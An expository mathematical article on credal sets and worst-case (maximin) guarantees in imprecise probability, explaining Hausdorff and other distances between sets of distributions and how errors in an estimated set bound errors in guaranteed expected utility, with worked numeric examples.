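# Distances between sets of probability distributions and the continuity of worst-case guarantees

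## What does a worst-case guarantee over a set of distributions promise?

In standard decision theory, an agent assigns a probability to every outcome and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. Often nobody has good grounds for exact probabilities. In the theory of imprecise probability, the agent may then hold a set of probability distributions instead. A cautious agent scores each action by its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. This score guarantees that the action does at least that well on average, whichever distribution in the set is the true one.

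The set usually comes from limited data or a rough model, so it is likely to be slightly wrong. The guarantee may then be slightly or badly wrong. Telling these cases apart requires a distance between sets of distributions, which makes "slightly" precise.

An agent can choose between two actions. Action A succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and the agent knows nothing more about that probability. Success has a utility of 1 and failure has a utility of 0. Action B always yields a utility of 0.58. A's worst-case expected utility is 0.6, which is higher than 0.58, so an agent that ranks actions by their worst case picks A.

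### Credal sets and lower expectations

The range from 0.6 to 0.8 describes a set of distributions over two outcomes, success and failure, with one distribution for each probability of success in the range. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, define a *credal set* as a nonempty, closed, convex set of probability distributions over the same outcomes, and they credit the term to the philosopher Isaac Levi. "Closed" means that the set contains its limit points. The range includes its ends, so it has a worst distribution and not just a sequence of ever worse ones. "Convex" means that the set contains every mixture of its members. For example, choosing between 0.6 and 0.8 by a fair coin toss gives a 0.7 probability of success, which is also in the range.

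Requiring the set of distributions to be convex and closed barely restricts a worst-case reasoner. The expected utility of a mixture is an average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it never falls below the lowest of them. Adding limit points does not lower the worst case either, as long as the utility is bounded and continuous. An agent whose set is not convex or closed can therefore add the missing mixtures and limit points to get a credal set, and its ranking of actions will stay the same.

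The *lower expectation* of a function f over a credal set K is the smallest expected value that f has under any member of K:

E_K(f) = min { E_P(f) : P in K }

The lower expectation is the ordinary expected value if K has a single member, and the smallest value of f if K contains every distribution over the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes the set as a "credal committee", in which each distribution represents one member's opinion. The lower expectation is then the lowest expected value of f according to any member.

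Peter Walley, who built a general theory around such sets, called the number a *lower prevision* and interpreted it as a price. In *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, Troffaes (2018) explains this price as the supremum of what the agent would pay to receive f. In the example, the agent would pay anything below 0.6 for the proceeds of A.

### The guarantee and its limits

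A *policy* is the agent's plan of action, which in the example is the choice of A or B. The *guarantee* of a policy is the lower expectation of its utility, and the *maximin value* is the largest guarantee of any available policy. Different policies may lead to different sets of distributions, so Kosoy (2025), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, attaches a separate credal set to each "arm", an option the agent can choose in each round. In the notation of Kosoy and Pathak, a hypothesis h assigns the credal set h(x) to option x, the guarantee of x is v_h(x), and the maximin value is V_h. For the two actions above, v(A) = 0.6, v(B) = 0.58 and V = 0.6.

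Troffaes treats the problem as a game against nature. The agent moves first, and nature then picks whichever member of the set makes the agent's expected gain smallest. The guarantee doesn't require nature to be hostile. If the true distribution P is in K, then E_P(f) is one of the numbers over which the minimum is taken, so it is at least E_K(f). A single try of A can still fail and yield nothing, because 0.6 bounds an average. If A really succeeds with probability 0.5, the true distribution is outside the set and the agent has no guarantee. If A succeeds with probability 0.8, the agent does better than 0.6 on average. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) makes this last point by contrasting a lower-bound guarantee with an average-case prediction.

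The guarantee holds even if the probability changes from round to round. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) lets nature pick a new member of the set in every round, and the choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. An agent that plays A a hundred times still has an expected total of at least 60, because the bound of 0.6 applies to each round whatever happened before it.

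This is the main reason why infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that Kosoy and Appel have developed, uses sets as hypotheses: the true environment need not appear in the agent's class of models, and only has to satisfy some hypothesis in that class. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, while for the people around it only a set of distributions will do. (The full theory works with infradistributions, which generalise credal sets.)

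Securing the highest floor can mean giving up higher expected utility under other distributions. Suppose B yielded 0.65 instead of 0.58. Maximin would now choose B, although A has the higher expected utility over three quarters of its range. Troffaes compares maximin with several other rules. One of them, maximality, discards an option only when another option has a higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. With B at 0.65, it would discard neither action, and the agent would need another way to choose between them. In favour of maximin, Kosoy and Pathak note that it follows from natural axioms on preferences. Maximin is also the obvious rule for an agent that wants a floor under its expected utility, since by definition it picks the option with the highest floor.

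Maximin depends heavily on where the edges of the set lie. Troffaes considers a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, with six bets on offer. If an agent settles on one probability in that range, one bet is best below 2/5, another between 2/5 and 2/3, and a third above 2/3. Maximin avoids this arbitrary choice and selects a bet that pays 2.35 however the coin lands. The bet with the next-highest guarantee pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, so its expected payoff is 2 plus the probability of heads, or 2.28 at worst. If the lower end of the range were 0.36, that worst case would be 2.36 and maximin would select this bet instead. An agent that uses maximin therefore has to justify the ends of its range instead of a single probability.

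### Three distances between single distributions

Distances between sets build on distances between their members, and three of these matter here.

*Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For finitely or countably many outcomes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. If one version of A succeeds with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.8, their probabilities of success differ by 0.2 and so do their probabilities of failure, so their total variation distance is 0.2. The distance lies between 0 and 1. It is also the largest possible difference between the two distributions' expected utilities when utility takes values between 0 and 1.

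The *Kantorovich–Rubinstein (KR) distance* takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. A function's Lipschitz constant is the greatest rate at which it changes per unit of distance between outcomes. The KR distance is the largest difference between two distributions' expectations of a function whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*, call it the Wasserstein or Kantorovich metric and give an equivalent description. If each distribution is a heap of probability, the KR distance is the smallest average distance that the probability must move to turn the first heap into the second.

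*Fundamentals of Stein's method* (2011) defines both total variation and the KR distance as the largest gap in expectation over a class of test functions. Total variation uses the functions that are 1 on an event and 0 off it, while the KR distance uses the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1.

Two distributions can converge in KR distance without getting any closer in total variation. Let one distribution put all its probability on the point 0 of the real line, and let the other put all of it on 1/n. The event "the outcome is exactly 0" has probability 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so the total variation distance is 1 for every n. For the KR distance, the gap in expectation of a function h is |h(0) − h(1/n)|. If h has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, this gap is at most 1/n, and h(x) = x attains it, so the KR distance is exactly 1/n, which tends to 0 as n grows.

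The opposite can happen when outcomes may lie arbitrarily far apart. Gibbs and Su compare a distribution that puts probability 1/n on the point n and the rest on 0 with one that puts everything on 0. The total variation distance is 1/n, but the KR distance is 1 for every n, because a mass of 1/n has to move a distance of n. Infra-Bayesian texts avoid this by also requiring the test functions to take values between −1 and 1. The distance in the example is then 2/n once n is at least 2, so it shrinks to 0 as n grows. The extra requirement matters little on a bounded set of outcomes. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) notes that on such a set the bounded-Lipschitz distance, which caps its test functions similarly, agrees with the KR distance up to a constant factor.

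With finitely many outcomes, the choice between total variation and KR distance mostly affects scale. Gibbs and Su show that the KR distance is at most the total variation distance times the greatest distance between two outcomes, and at least the total variation distance times the smallest. If success and failure are 1 apart, the bounds coincide, and the two versions of A are 0.2 apart under either distance. With infinitely many outcomes, distinct outcomes can be arbitrarily close together, so the lower bound can be zero and a small KR distance need not imply a small total variation distance.

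*Hellinger distance* compares the square roots of probabilities. For finitely or countably many outcomes, Appel and Kosoy sum the squared differences between the square roots, halve the sum and take its square root, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Gibbs and Su leave out the halving, so their values run up to √2, and constants from the two papers don't match without conversion. For the two versions of A, the distance in the first convention is about 0.156. Hellinger and total variation distance always go to zero together, though possibly at different speeds, because total variation lies between D² and √2·D, where D is the Hellinger distance in the first convention. For independent observations, the values of 1 − D² multiply, which makes Hellinger distance convenient in proofs about learning from data.

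### An estimated set in place of the true one

Now let K be the true credal set, in the sense that nature may pick any member of it and nothing else, and let K' be the set with which the agent computes. Write u_π for the utility that policy π yields. The agent can go wrong in two ways. It can misstate the guarantee of a policy, by

|E_K'(u_π) − E_K(u_π)|

and it can choose the wrong policy. If π' is the policy with the largest guarantee under K', acting on K' costs the agent

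max_π E_K(u_π) − E_K(u_π')

in guaranteed utility. Both expectations in this second expression use the true set, because that is the set from which nature picks.

The two errors need not occur together. If the true range for A is 0.6 to 0.8, as before, and the agent estimates 0.55 to 0.8, it understates A's guarantee by 0.05. It therefore switches to B and gets 0.58 instead of a guaranteed 0.6, a loss of 0.02. If it estimates 0.65 to 0.8 instead, the guarantee is again off by 0.05, but the agent still correctly picks A. Its only error is that it counts on at least 0.65 when it may get 0.6. If B yielded a certain 0.63, the same overestimate would also lead to a worse choice, because the agent would give up 0.63 for a guarantee of 0.6.

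An error in the set can also leave a guarantee unchanged. An estimate of 0.6 to 0.9 has the wrong upper end, but A's guarantee stays the same because it depends only on the lower end. The guarantee for a bet that pays 1 when A fails depends on the upper end, so it drops from 0.2 to 0.1. The size of the error in the guarantee therefore depends on the utility function as well as on the two sets.

Researchers in distributionally robust optimization, who minimise an objective under the worst distribution in an "ambiguity set", study the same question as quantitative stability analysis. *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity* (2024) formulates it as how a change in the ambiguity set affects the optimal value and the set of optimal solutions. For the agent with its estimated set, the question is whether the error in the guarantee and the loss from acting on it both go to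 zero as K' approaches K, and how fast. The answer depends on the choice of distance, as the point masses at 0 and 1/n show. If each is treated as a credal set with one member, their guarantees differ by 1/n for a utility equal to the outcome. For a utility that is 1 at exactly 0 and 0 elsewhere, the guarantees differ by 1 for every n, even though the KR distance between the two distributions goes to zero as n grows.

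## How is the distance between two sets of distributions measured?

An estimated credal set K' can leave out distributions that are in the true set K, and it can include distributions that aren't. The usual distance between sets starts with one number for each kind of error.

Let d be any distance between single distributions. The distance from a distribution P to the set K' is the distance from P to the nearest member of K'. The *directed distance* from K to K' is the largest such distance for any P in K, so it measures how far the worst-placed member of K lies from K':

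D(K → K') = max { min { d(P, Q) : Q in K' } : P in K }

The *Hausdorff distance* is the larger of the two directed distances:

H(K, K') = max { D(K → K'), D(K' → K) }

Suppose that action A's true probability of success is between 0.6 and 0.8, and that the agent estimates it as between 0.65 and 0.7. The total variation distance between two success probabilities is the absolute difference between them. In the true range, 0.6 is 0.05 from the estimated range and 0.8 is 0.1 from it, so the directed distance from the true set to the estimate is 0.1. The directed distance from the estimate to the true set is 0, because the true range contains the whole estimated range. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two directed distances, which is 0.1. The Hausdorff distance between any two ranges is the larger of the gap between their lower ends and the gap between their upper ends.

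The Hausdorff distance bounds the error in a guarantee but does not distinguish overconfidence from excess caution, and the difference matters to the agent. If the true range is 0.6 to 0.8, an estimate of 0.65 to 0.7 leaves out bad cases, so the agent overstates the guarantee by 0.05 for A and by 0.1 for a bet that pays 1 when A fails. If the truth and the estimate were swapped, the agent would understate both guarantees by the same amounts. The Hausdorff distance is 0.1 either way.

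Sometimes only one direction matters. In *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025) replace a computationally demanding reference model, which combines the predictions of several neural networks into a credal set, with a single network that outputs one probability for each class. To turn this output into a credal set, the method multiplies each class probability by its own factor between 1 and some upper limit, rescales the results to add up to 1, and keeps every distribution that can arise this way. They choose the upper limit on separate inputs so that the directed total variation distance from the reference set to the new set stays within a tolerance on average. This direction suits their aim of not underestimating the worst-case expected loss under the reference set, since extra distributions in the new set can never cause an underestimate.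 However, with extra distributions the classifier must list more candidate labels to reach the same guaranteed probability of including the right one.

Caprio and colleagues also explain why they tolerate a small directed distance instead of requiring the new set to contain the reference set. For example, the distributions (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) and (0.49995, 0.49995, 0.0001) over three classes are only 0.0099 apart in total variation. The set around the first distribution contains the second only if the upper limit is at least 101, because the probability of the third class must shrink about a hundredfold relative to the others. With that limit, the set includes distributions that give the first class any probability from about 0.01 to 0.99.

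### The choice of distance between members

Each distance between single distributions gives a different Hausdorff distance. For example, let K contain only the point mass at 0, and let K' contain all mixtures of the point masses at 0 and 1/n. The directed distance from K to K' is 0 because K lies inside K'. In the other direction, the member of K' farthest from K is the point mass at 1/n, whose distance from K is 1/n in KR distance and 1 in total variation. As n grows, K' therefore converges to K under the Hausdorff distance built on KR distance, but stays at distance 1 under the one built on total variation.

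The choice of distance can also change which member of a set is farthest from the other set. Suppose the true range of success probabilities is 0 to 0.5 and the estimated range is 0.01 to 0.48. Under total variation, the upper end of the true range is farthest from the estimate, at 0.02, while the lower end is 0.01 away. Under Hellinger distance, the lower end is farthest, at about 0.071, while the upper end is about 0.014 away. Hellinger distance is far more sensitive to changes in probabilities near 0, so an agent that uses it needs better estimates of rare events to achieve the same distance.

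*Generalized Divergence Measures and Weak Convergence for the Sets of Probability Measures* (Li and Yu, 2025) applies the same construction to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities. KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a metric even between single distributions. For the compact convex sets that Li and Yu consider, the directed KL divergence from K to K' is zero exactly when K' contains K. They also prove that the Hausdorff distance in total variation is at most the square root of half the larger directed KL divergence. For the ranges 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.65 to 0.7, the larger divergence is about 0.026, so the bound is 0.113, compared with an actual distance of 0.1.

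No such bound holds in reverse. Suppose one set contains every success probability from 1 − 1/n to 1, and the other contains only certain success. Their Hausdorff distance in total variation is 1/n, but the directed KL divergence from the first set to the second is infinite for every n, because failure is possible in the first set but has probability zero in the second.

### Closed sets and convex hulls

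A metric must be symmetric, obey the triangle inequality and be zero only between a set and itself. The Hausdorff distance is symmetric because it takes the larger of the two one-way distances. It obeys the triangle inequality because d does. To get from a member of K to a third set K'', one can go to the nearest member of K' and from there to the nearest member of K''. The first step is no longer than H(K, K'), and the second is no longer than H(K', K'').

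The remaining condition fails for sets that are not closed. Compare the range 0.6 to 0.8 including its ends with the same range without its ends. The value 0.6 is missing from the open range, but the open range contains values as close to 0.6 as one likes. With infima and suprema in place of minima and maxima, both directed distances are 0 even though the sets differ. If a set is closed, any distribution at distance 0 from it belongs to it, so a directed distance of 0 means containment, and a Hausdorff distance of 0 means that the sets are equal. Li and Yu accordingly call their total variation distance between arbitrary sets a semi-metric. It becomes a metric when they restrict it to weakly compact sets, in which every sequence has a subsequence that converges weakly to a member, on a complete separable outcome space. (Distributions converge weakly when the expectation of every bounded continuous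 function converges.)

Sets don't have to be convex for the distance to be a metric, but without convexity the distance can be positive even when no guarantee differs. For example, a set containing only the success probabilities 0.6 and 0.8 gives every utility the same guarantee as the full range from 0.6 to 0.8, because the range only adds mixtures of the two. But the Hausdorff distance between these sets is 0.1, because the range includes 0.7, which is 0.1 from both 0.6 and 0.8. The *convex hull* of a set adds all mixtures of its members. If the agent replaces the two-member set with its convex hull, the distance becomes 0, which is correct for an agent that only cares about worst cases.

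Taking the convex hulls of two sets never moves them further apart. Caprio, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Fixed Points and Envelope Dynamics on Credal Hyperspaces* by taking a mixture of members of one set and replacing each component with a nearby member of the other set, keeping the weights. If each component moves by less than r, so does the mixture. An agent can therefore estimate a finite list of distributions and then take the hull without increasing its error. The proof uses a metric for which the distance between two mixtures is at most the weighted average of the distances between their components. Total variation and KR distance also have this property. Squared Hellinger distance has it too, which is enough for the same conclusion to hold for Hellinger distance.

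Convexity also makes directed distances easier to compute. When K is the convex hull of finitely many distributions, some corner of K is at least as far from K' as every other member of K, so we only need to measure the distance from each corner to K'. The member of K' nearest to a corner of K need not be a corner of K'.

### Kroupa's theorem

A lower prevision assigns a lower expectation to every function on the outcomes. Each credal set K determines a lower prevision E_K, and Walley proved that different credal sets determine different lower previsions. Given E_K, K is the set of all distributions P with E_P(f) ≥ E_K(f) for every f. Kroupa (2009), in *Affinity and Continuity of Credal Set Operator*, asked whether this correspondence also preserves closeness.

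Kroupa proved that, for finitely many outcomes, the map from lower previsions to credal sets is a homeomorphism. This means that the map is a one-to-one correspondence and that credal sets K_n converge to K in Hausdorff distance exactly when their lower previsions E_{K_n}(f) converge to E_K(f) for every function f. The proof uses the known result from convex analysis that compact convex sets converge exactly when the minimum of every linear function over them converges.

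For an agent with finitely many outcomes, this means that the estimated set approaches the true one if and only if the error in the guarantee of every fixed utility goes to zero. Kroupa's theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence, but under total variation the Hausdorff distance equals the largest error in the guarantee over all utilities with values between 0 and 1.

Kroupa measures the distance between single distributions with the Euclidean norm and notes that any equivalent metric makes the same sequences of sets converge. With finitely many outcomes, total variation, KR and Hellinger distance are all equivalent to Euclidean distance. The agent's choice among them affects the measured size of an error and how fast it shrinks, but not whether it shrinks to zero.

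The correspondence preserves averages as well. Averaging the lower previsions of the ranges 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.65 to 0.7 gives the lower prevision of the range 0.625 to 0.75, whose ends are the averages of the original ends. Kroupa also uses the theorem to justify approximating complicated credal sets. Every credal set on finitely many outcomes is the limit of simple polytopes, which are sets with finitely many corners and the same number of faces meeting at each corner. The lower expectations over these polytopes converge to those over the credal set. The general argument is not constructive, so an agent can't use it to find which polytope to use.

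Kroupa left infinite outcome spaces for later work. The fixed-point paper by Caprio and colleagues gives a counterpart for outcomes in a compact metric space, such as a closed interval, using a Hausdorff distance built on a metric for weak convergence. They describe each credal set by the highest expected value it gives each function in a countable list of continuous functions, and show that two sets are close exactly when these sequences are close term by term. The choice of metric now matters, as in the earlier example of the point masses at 0 and 1/n.

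Caprio and colleagues also show that the credal sets on such a space form a compact space, so any sequence of estimated sets has a subsequence that converges to a credal set. If every estimate in the sequence contains the true set, the limit contains it too.

### The maximal distance between members

In *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains*, Škulj (2018) also uses the *maximal distance*, which is the greatest distance between a member of one set and a member of the other. His formula for it in terms of expectations comes from *Coefficients of ergodicity for Markov chains with uncertain parameters* (Škulj and Hable, 2013). Under total variation, the maximal distance is the largest gap, over all functions with values between 0 and 1, between a function's highest expected value over one set and its lowest over the other.

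The maximal distance between the ranges 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.65 to 0.7 is 0.15, the gap between 0.8 and 0.65. The wider range's maximal distance from itself is 0.2, so by this measure it is closer to the narrower range than to itself. Škulj uses a set's distance from itself to measure how imprecise the set is.

The maximal distance is useful for bounding how different two unknown distributions can be when one comes from each set. It is a poor measure of the error in an estimated set, since even a perfect estimate of the range 0.6 to 0.8 would have an error of 0.2. An agent that minimised the maximal distance would choose the single probability 0.7, which is at most 0.1 from every member of the range. It would then expect a guarantee of 0.7 from action A when the true guarantee is 0.6.

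### What lower probabilities leave out

The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any member of a credal set gives it. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (Chau, Caprio and Muandet, 2025) measures the distance between lower probabilities instead of between credal sets. It starts from the definition shared by total variation and KR distance, which is the largest gap in expectation over a class of test functions. Lower probabilities need a different notion of expectation because they can sum to less than 1 over all outcomes. For action A, the lower probabilities of success and failure are 0.6 and 0.2, which sum to 0.8.

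Chau and colleagues use the *Choquet integral*. For a bounded function f and a lower probability L, it is

C_L(f) = min f + ∫ L(f ≥ t) dt,

where t runs from the lowest to the highest value of f. In other words, one raises a threshold t through the range of f and adds up the lower probabilities that f reaches it. The *integral imprecise probability metric* between L and L' is the largest value of |C_L(f) − C_L'(f)| over the chosen test functions. If L and L' are ordinary probability distributions, it reduces to the usual distance for those test functions. If the test functions are 1 on an event and 0 off it, it is the largest difference between the two lower probabilities of the same event. For the ranges 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.65 to 0.7, the lower probabilities of success differ by 0.05 and those of failure by 0.1, so the distance is 0.1, the same as the Hausdorff distance.

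The agreement follows from having only two outcomes, because the lower probabilities of success and failure fix both ends of the range. With three outcomes, different credal sets can have the same lower probabilities. A distribution over outcomes a, b and c can be written as a triple. The hexagon is the credal set whose corners are all six orderings of (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), and the triangle is the credal set whose corners are only the three even permutations: (1/6, 1/3, 1/2), (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). In both sets the probability of each outcome ranges from 1/6 to 1/2, so each outcome has a lower probability of 1/6 and each pair has a lower probability of 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Every event therefore has the same lower probability under both sets, so every integral imprecise probability metric between them is zero.

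The guarantees nevertheless differ. Let the utility be 1 for a, 0 for b and 1/2 for c. The expected utility at the triangle's corners is 5/12, 5/12 and 2/3, so the triangle's guarantee is 5/12. The hexagon also has the corner (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), where the expected utility is 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3. The two remaining corners both give 7/12, so the hexagon's guarantee is 1/3. Suppose an agent can choose between this gamble and a sure 3/8. If the true set is the hexagon, the agent should take the sure 3/8, but if it computes with the triangle, it picks the gamble and lowers its guaranteed utility by 1/24.

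The Hausdorff distance separates the two sets. The triangle lies inside the hexagon, so the directed distance from the triangle to the hexagon is 0. In the other direction, take the hexagon's corner (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), which the triangle lacks. The member of the triangle nearest to it in total variation is (1/4, 5/12, 1/3), halfway between two of the triangle's corners, at a distance of 1/12. By symmetry, the distance is the same for the other two corners that the triangle lacks. The Hausdorff distance is therefore 1/12, which equals the difference between the two guarantees. The maximal distance doesn't separate the sets, because it is 1/3 both between them and from each set to itself.

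The Choquet integral of this utility is 1/3. For thresholds up to 1/2, the relevant event is "a or c", with lower probability 1/2, and for higher thresholds it is a alone, with lower probability 1/6, so the integral is half of 1/2 plus half of 1/6. This equals the hexagon's guarantee but is lower than the triangle's. Chau and colleagues prove that the Choquet integral never exceeds the guarantee, so an agent that relies on it never overestimates the guarantee. The two are equal if the lower probability is 2-monotone, which means that L(A or B) + L(A and B) ≥ L(A) + L(B) for all events A and B, and the credal set contains every distribution that respects the lower probabilities, as the hexagon does. Chau and colleagues state only the first condition, which is not enough on its own, because the lower probability in this example is 2-monotone and the triangle's guarantee is still higher than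 the Choquet integral.

González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, point out that distinct credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities, so measures computed from these probabilities may fail to tell the sets apart. They propose measuring the uncertainty in a credal set directly, by half the largest distance between two of its members, which is half of Škulj's maximal distance from the set to itself. They prove that the total variation version of this measure still depends only on the lower and upper probabilities, and it is 1/6 for both the hexagon and the triangle. A distance that takes the positions of the outcomes into account can tell the two sets apart. If b, c and a lie at 0, 1/2 and 1 on a line, the measure based on KR distance is 1/6 for the hexagon and 1/8 for the triangle.

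Comparing the lower probabilities of events is enough for some common kinds of credal sets. Škulj considers sets that contain every distribution consistent with their lower probabilities. If the lower probabilities of two such sets are 2-monotone, the largest difference between them over all events equals the largest difference in guarantee over all utilities with values between 0 and 1. This result covers sets defined by an interval for the probability of each outcome, such as the hexagon, where each interval runs from 1/6 to 1/2.

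Škulj also shows that a small difference in other kinds of bounds can produce a larger difference between the sets. Take outcomes x, y and z, and let a credal set contain all distributions with P(y) ≥ 0.3 and 0.1·P(x) + P(y) ≤ 0.305. Since P(y) is at least 0.3, P(x) can be at most 0.05. If the second bound is 0.306 instead, P(x) can be as high as 0.06. For a utility of 0 at x, 1/2 at y and 1 at z, the guarantee falls from 0.80 to 0.79. Changing the bound by 0.001 therefore changes the guarantee by 0.01, which is also the Hausdorff distance between the two sets in total variation.

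## How much can the guarantee change when the set changes a little?

In Škulj's example, the guarantee fell by exactly the Hausdorff distance between the two sets, and the guarantees of the hexagon and the triangle also differed by exactly the distance between those sets. Li and Lin (2015), in *Generalized Wasserstein Distance and Weak Convergence of Sublinear Expectations*, proved a general equality of this kind for the Hausdorff distance built on KR distance. This equality gives a sharp bound on the error in the agent's guarantee, which also limits the error in the maximin value and the loss from acting on an estimated set. The agent's choice of policy, however, can change abruptly after a tiny change in the set.

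### Li and Lin's duality theorem

Let K and K' be two sets of distributions over the outcomes in a complete separable metric space. Li and Lin require each set to be convex and weakly compact, and they add a condition on remote outcomes. Fix some outcome o, and consider how much outcomes farther than R from o contribute to the expected distance from o. The largest such contribution under any member of the set must go to zero as R grows. Under these conditions,

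H(K, K') = max { |E_K(f) − E_K'(f)| : f has Lipschitz constant at most 1 },

where H uses the KR distance between members. (On some infinite outcome spaces the maximum is only a supremum.) Li and Lin write the theorem with upper expectations, the highest expected values over each set. The highest expected value of f is minus the lowest expected value of −f, and −f has the same Lipschitz constant as f, so both versions give the same number.

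With finitely many outcomes, every credal set meets all these conditions. The condition on remote outcomes also holds whenever the outcomes lie within a bounded distance of each other. A set fails that condition if it contains all of Gibbs and Su's distributions, which put probability 1/n on the point n and the rest on 0, because for every R the distributions with n above R have an expected distance of 1 from 0, all of it from outcomes beyond R.

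The proof starts with a single member P of K and the distance from P to K'. Li and Lin define the distance between two distributions by the cost of moving probability, and the KR duality formula turns this cost into a largest gap in expectation. The distance from P to K' is therefore

min_Q max_f [E_Q(f) − E_P(f)],

where Q ranges over K' and f over the functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. This is a game between two players. One picks Q to be as close to P as possible, and the other then picks f to make the gap between Q and P as large as possible. By Sion's minimax theorem, the result is the same if the players move in the opposite order:

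max_f min_Q [E_Q(f) − E_P(f)] = max_f [E_K'(f) − E_P(f)].

It remains to find the worst-placed P in K. For each f, the difference is largest when E_P(f) is smallest, and the smallest value of E_P(f) over K is E_K(f). So

D(K → K') = max_f [E_K'(f) − E_K(f)].

If K is the true set and K' the estimate, the right-hand side is the largest amount by which the agent can overstate a guarantee. Exchanging K and K' shows that D(K' → K) is the largest amount by which it can understate one. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of these two amounts, so it equals the largest error in either direction, which proves the theorem.

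Sion's theorem requires that both players choose from convex sets, that at least one of these sets be compact, and that the payoff be suitably continuous. The functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1 form a convex set, and K' is convex and weakly compact by assumption. The condition on remote outcomes keeps the payoff continuous in Q even when f is unbounded.

The order in which Q and f are chosen matters if K' is not convex. Suppose K' contains only the success probabilities 0.6 and 0.8, and P is 0.7. If Q is chosen first, there is always an f that gives a gap of 0.1. When Q is 0.6, this f is 1 for failure and 0 otherwise, and when Q is 0.8, it is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. If f is chosen first, Q can be the other probability for either of these functions, so the best f is constant, which gives a gap of 0. This is why the two-member set is 0.1 from its convex hull even though their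 guarantees agree. Li and Lin show that, without convexity, the Hausdorff distance is still at least as large as every difference in guarantee. The distance is therefore still a valid bound for an agent with a non-convex set, but it may be larger than necessary.

Compactness matters less than convexity. On a bounded outcome space, the same equality holds for any two convex sets, with infima and suprema in place of minima and maxima. The proof uses a hyperplane to separate a convex set from an open ball that doesn't meet it.

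The hexagon and the triangle illustrate the theorem if the outcomes b, c and a lie at 0, 1/2 and 1 on a line. The utility that separated the two sets is then the position of the outcome, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, and its two guarantees differ by 1/12. Moving 1/12 of the probability from b to a, over a distance of 1, turns the hexagon's corner (1/6, 1/2, 1/3) into the triangle's member (1/4, 5/12, 1/3), so the KR distance between them is 1/12. No member of the triangle is closer to this corner, because the utility's expected value at the corner is 1/12 below the triangle's guarantee. The hexagon's other two corners outside the triangle are only 1/24 away from it. The Hausdorff distance between the two sets is therefore 1/12, and by the theorem no utility with Lipschitz constant 1 has guarantees that differ by more.

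Li and Lin also extend the convergence result that Kroupa proved for finitely many outcomes. For sets that meet their conditions, K_n converges to K in this distance exactly when E_{K_n}(f) converges to E_K(f) for every continuous function f that grows at most linearly with distance. Continuous utilities without a Lipschitz constant therefore have guarantees that converge, though at no particular rate, while for open and closed events Li and Lin obtain only one-sided limits. (The infra-KR metric extends the distance from credal sets to infradistributions.)

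### The Lipschitz bound

If a utility u has Lipschitz constant L, then u/L has Lipschitz constant 1, and the duality theorem gives

|E_K'(u) − E_K(u)| ≤ L · H(K, K').

For example, suppose the outcomes are the possible arrival times of a train, and each minute of delay lowers the agent's utility by at most 2 units. If the estimated set is within half a minute of the true set in Hausdorff distance, the agent's guarantee is off by at most 1 unit.

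The theorem is an equality, so no smaller bound holds for all utilities with Lipschitz constant L. For any two sets, some such utility attains the bound or comes arbitrarily close to it. The error for a particular utility can still be much smaller, as it was for A under the estimate of 0.6 to 0.9.

The proof also works with the infra-Bayesian test functions, whose values lie between −1 and 1, because they form a convex set. For a utility with Lipschitz constant L and values between −M and M, the error is then at most H times the larger of L and M. Under total variation, a utility with values between 0 and M needs no Lipschitz constant, and the error is at most M times the Hausdorff distance. An agent whose utility drops suddenly at some threshold can use this bound, but its estimate has to be close in total variation, not just in KR distance.

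The agent may also be wrong about its utility function. Škulj notes that replacing one function with another changes the upper expectation by at most the largest difference between the two functions at any outcome. The same bound holds for lower expectations. Using u' instead of u therefore adds at most the largest difference between them to the error from the set.

Researchers in distributionally robust optimization have proved similar bounds for losses. Sun and Xu (2013), in *Asymptotic Convergence Analysis for Distributional Robust Optimization and Equilibrium Problems*, use only the loss functions of the available decisions as test functions. For the agent, the distance between P and Q is then the largest difference between any available policy's expected utility under P and under Q. Sun and Xu call this a pseudometric because different distributions can be at distance 0. For instance,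 if every policy yields the same utility for two outcomes, distributions that differ only in how they divide probability between those outcomes are at distance 0. For each decision, Sun and Xu compare the endpoints of the intervals of expected loss that the two sets produce. They conclude that no decision's worst-case expected loss changes by more than the Hausdorff distance between the sets under this pseudometric.

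### Sets described by a few numbers

An agent seldom lists the members of its set, and might instead include every distribution within some radius of a best guess. *Quantitative stability analysis for minimax distributionally robust risk optimization* (Pichler and Xu, 2018) bounds the Hausdorff distance between two such balls by the distance between their centres and the difference between their radii. For KR distance and total variation, this follows from the triangle inequality. Suppose the radii are r and r' and the centres are δ apart. A member of the first ball is at most r + δ from the second centre. Mixing it with that centre moves it closer, and it reaches the second ball after moving at most r + δ − r'. For example, the range 0.6 to 0.8 is a ball of radius 0.1 around 0.7, and 0.55 to 0.75 is a ball of the same radius around 0.65, so the Hausdorff distance between them is 0.05. By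 the Lipschitz bound, a small error in the best guess or the radius causes only a small error in the guarantee.

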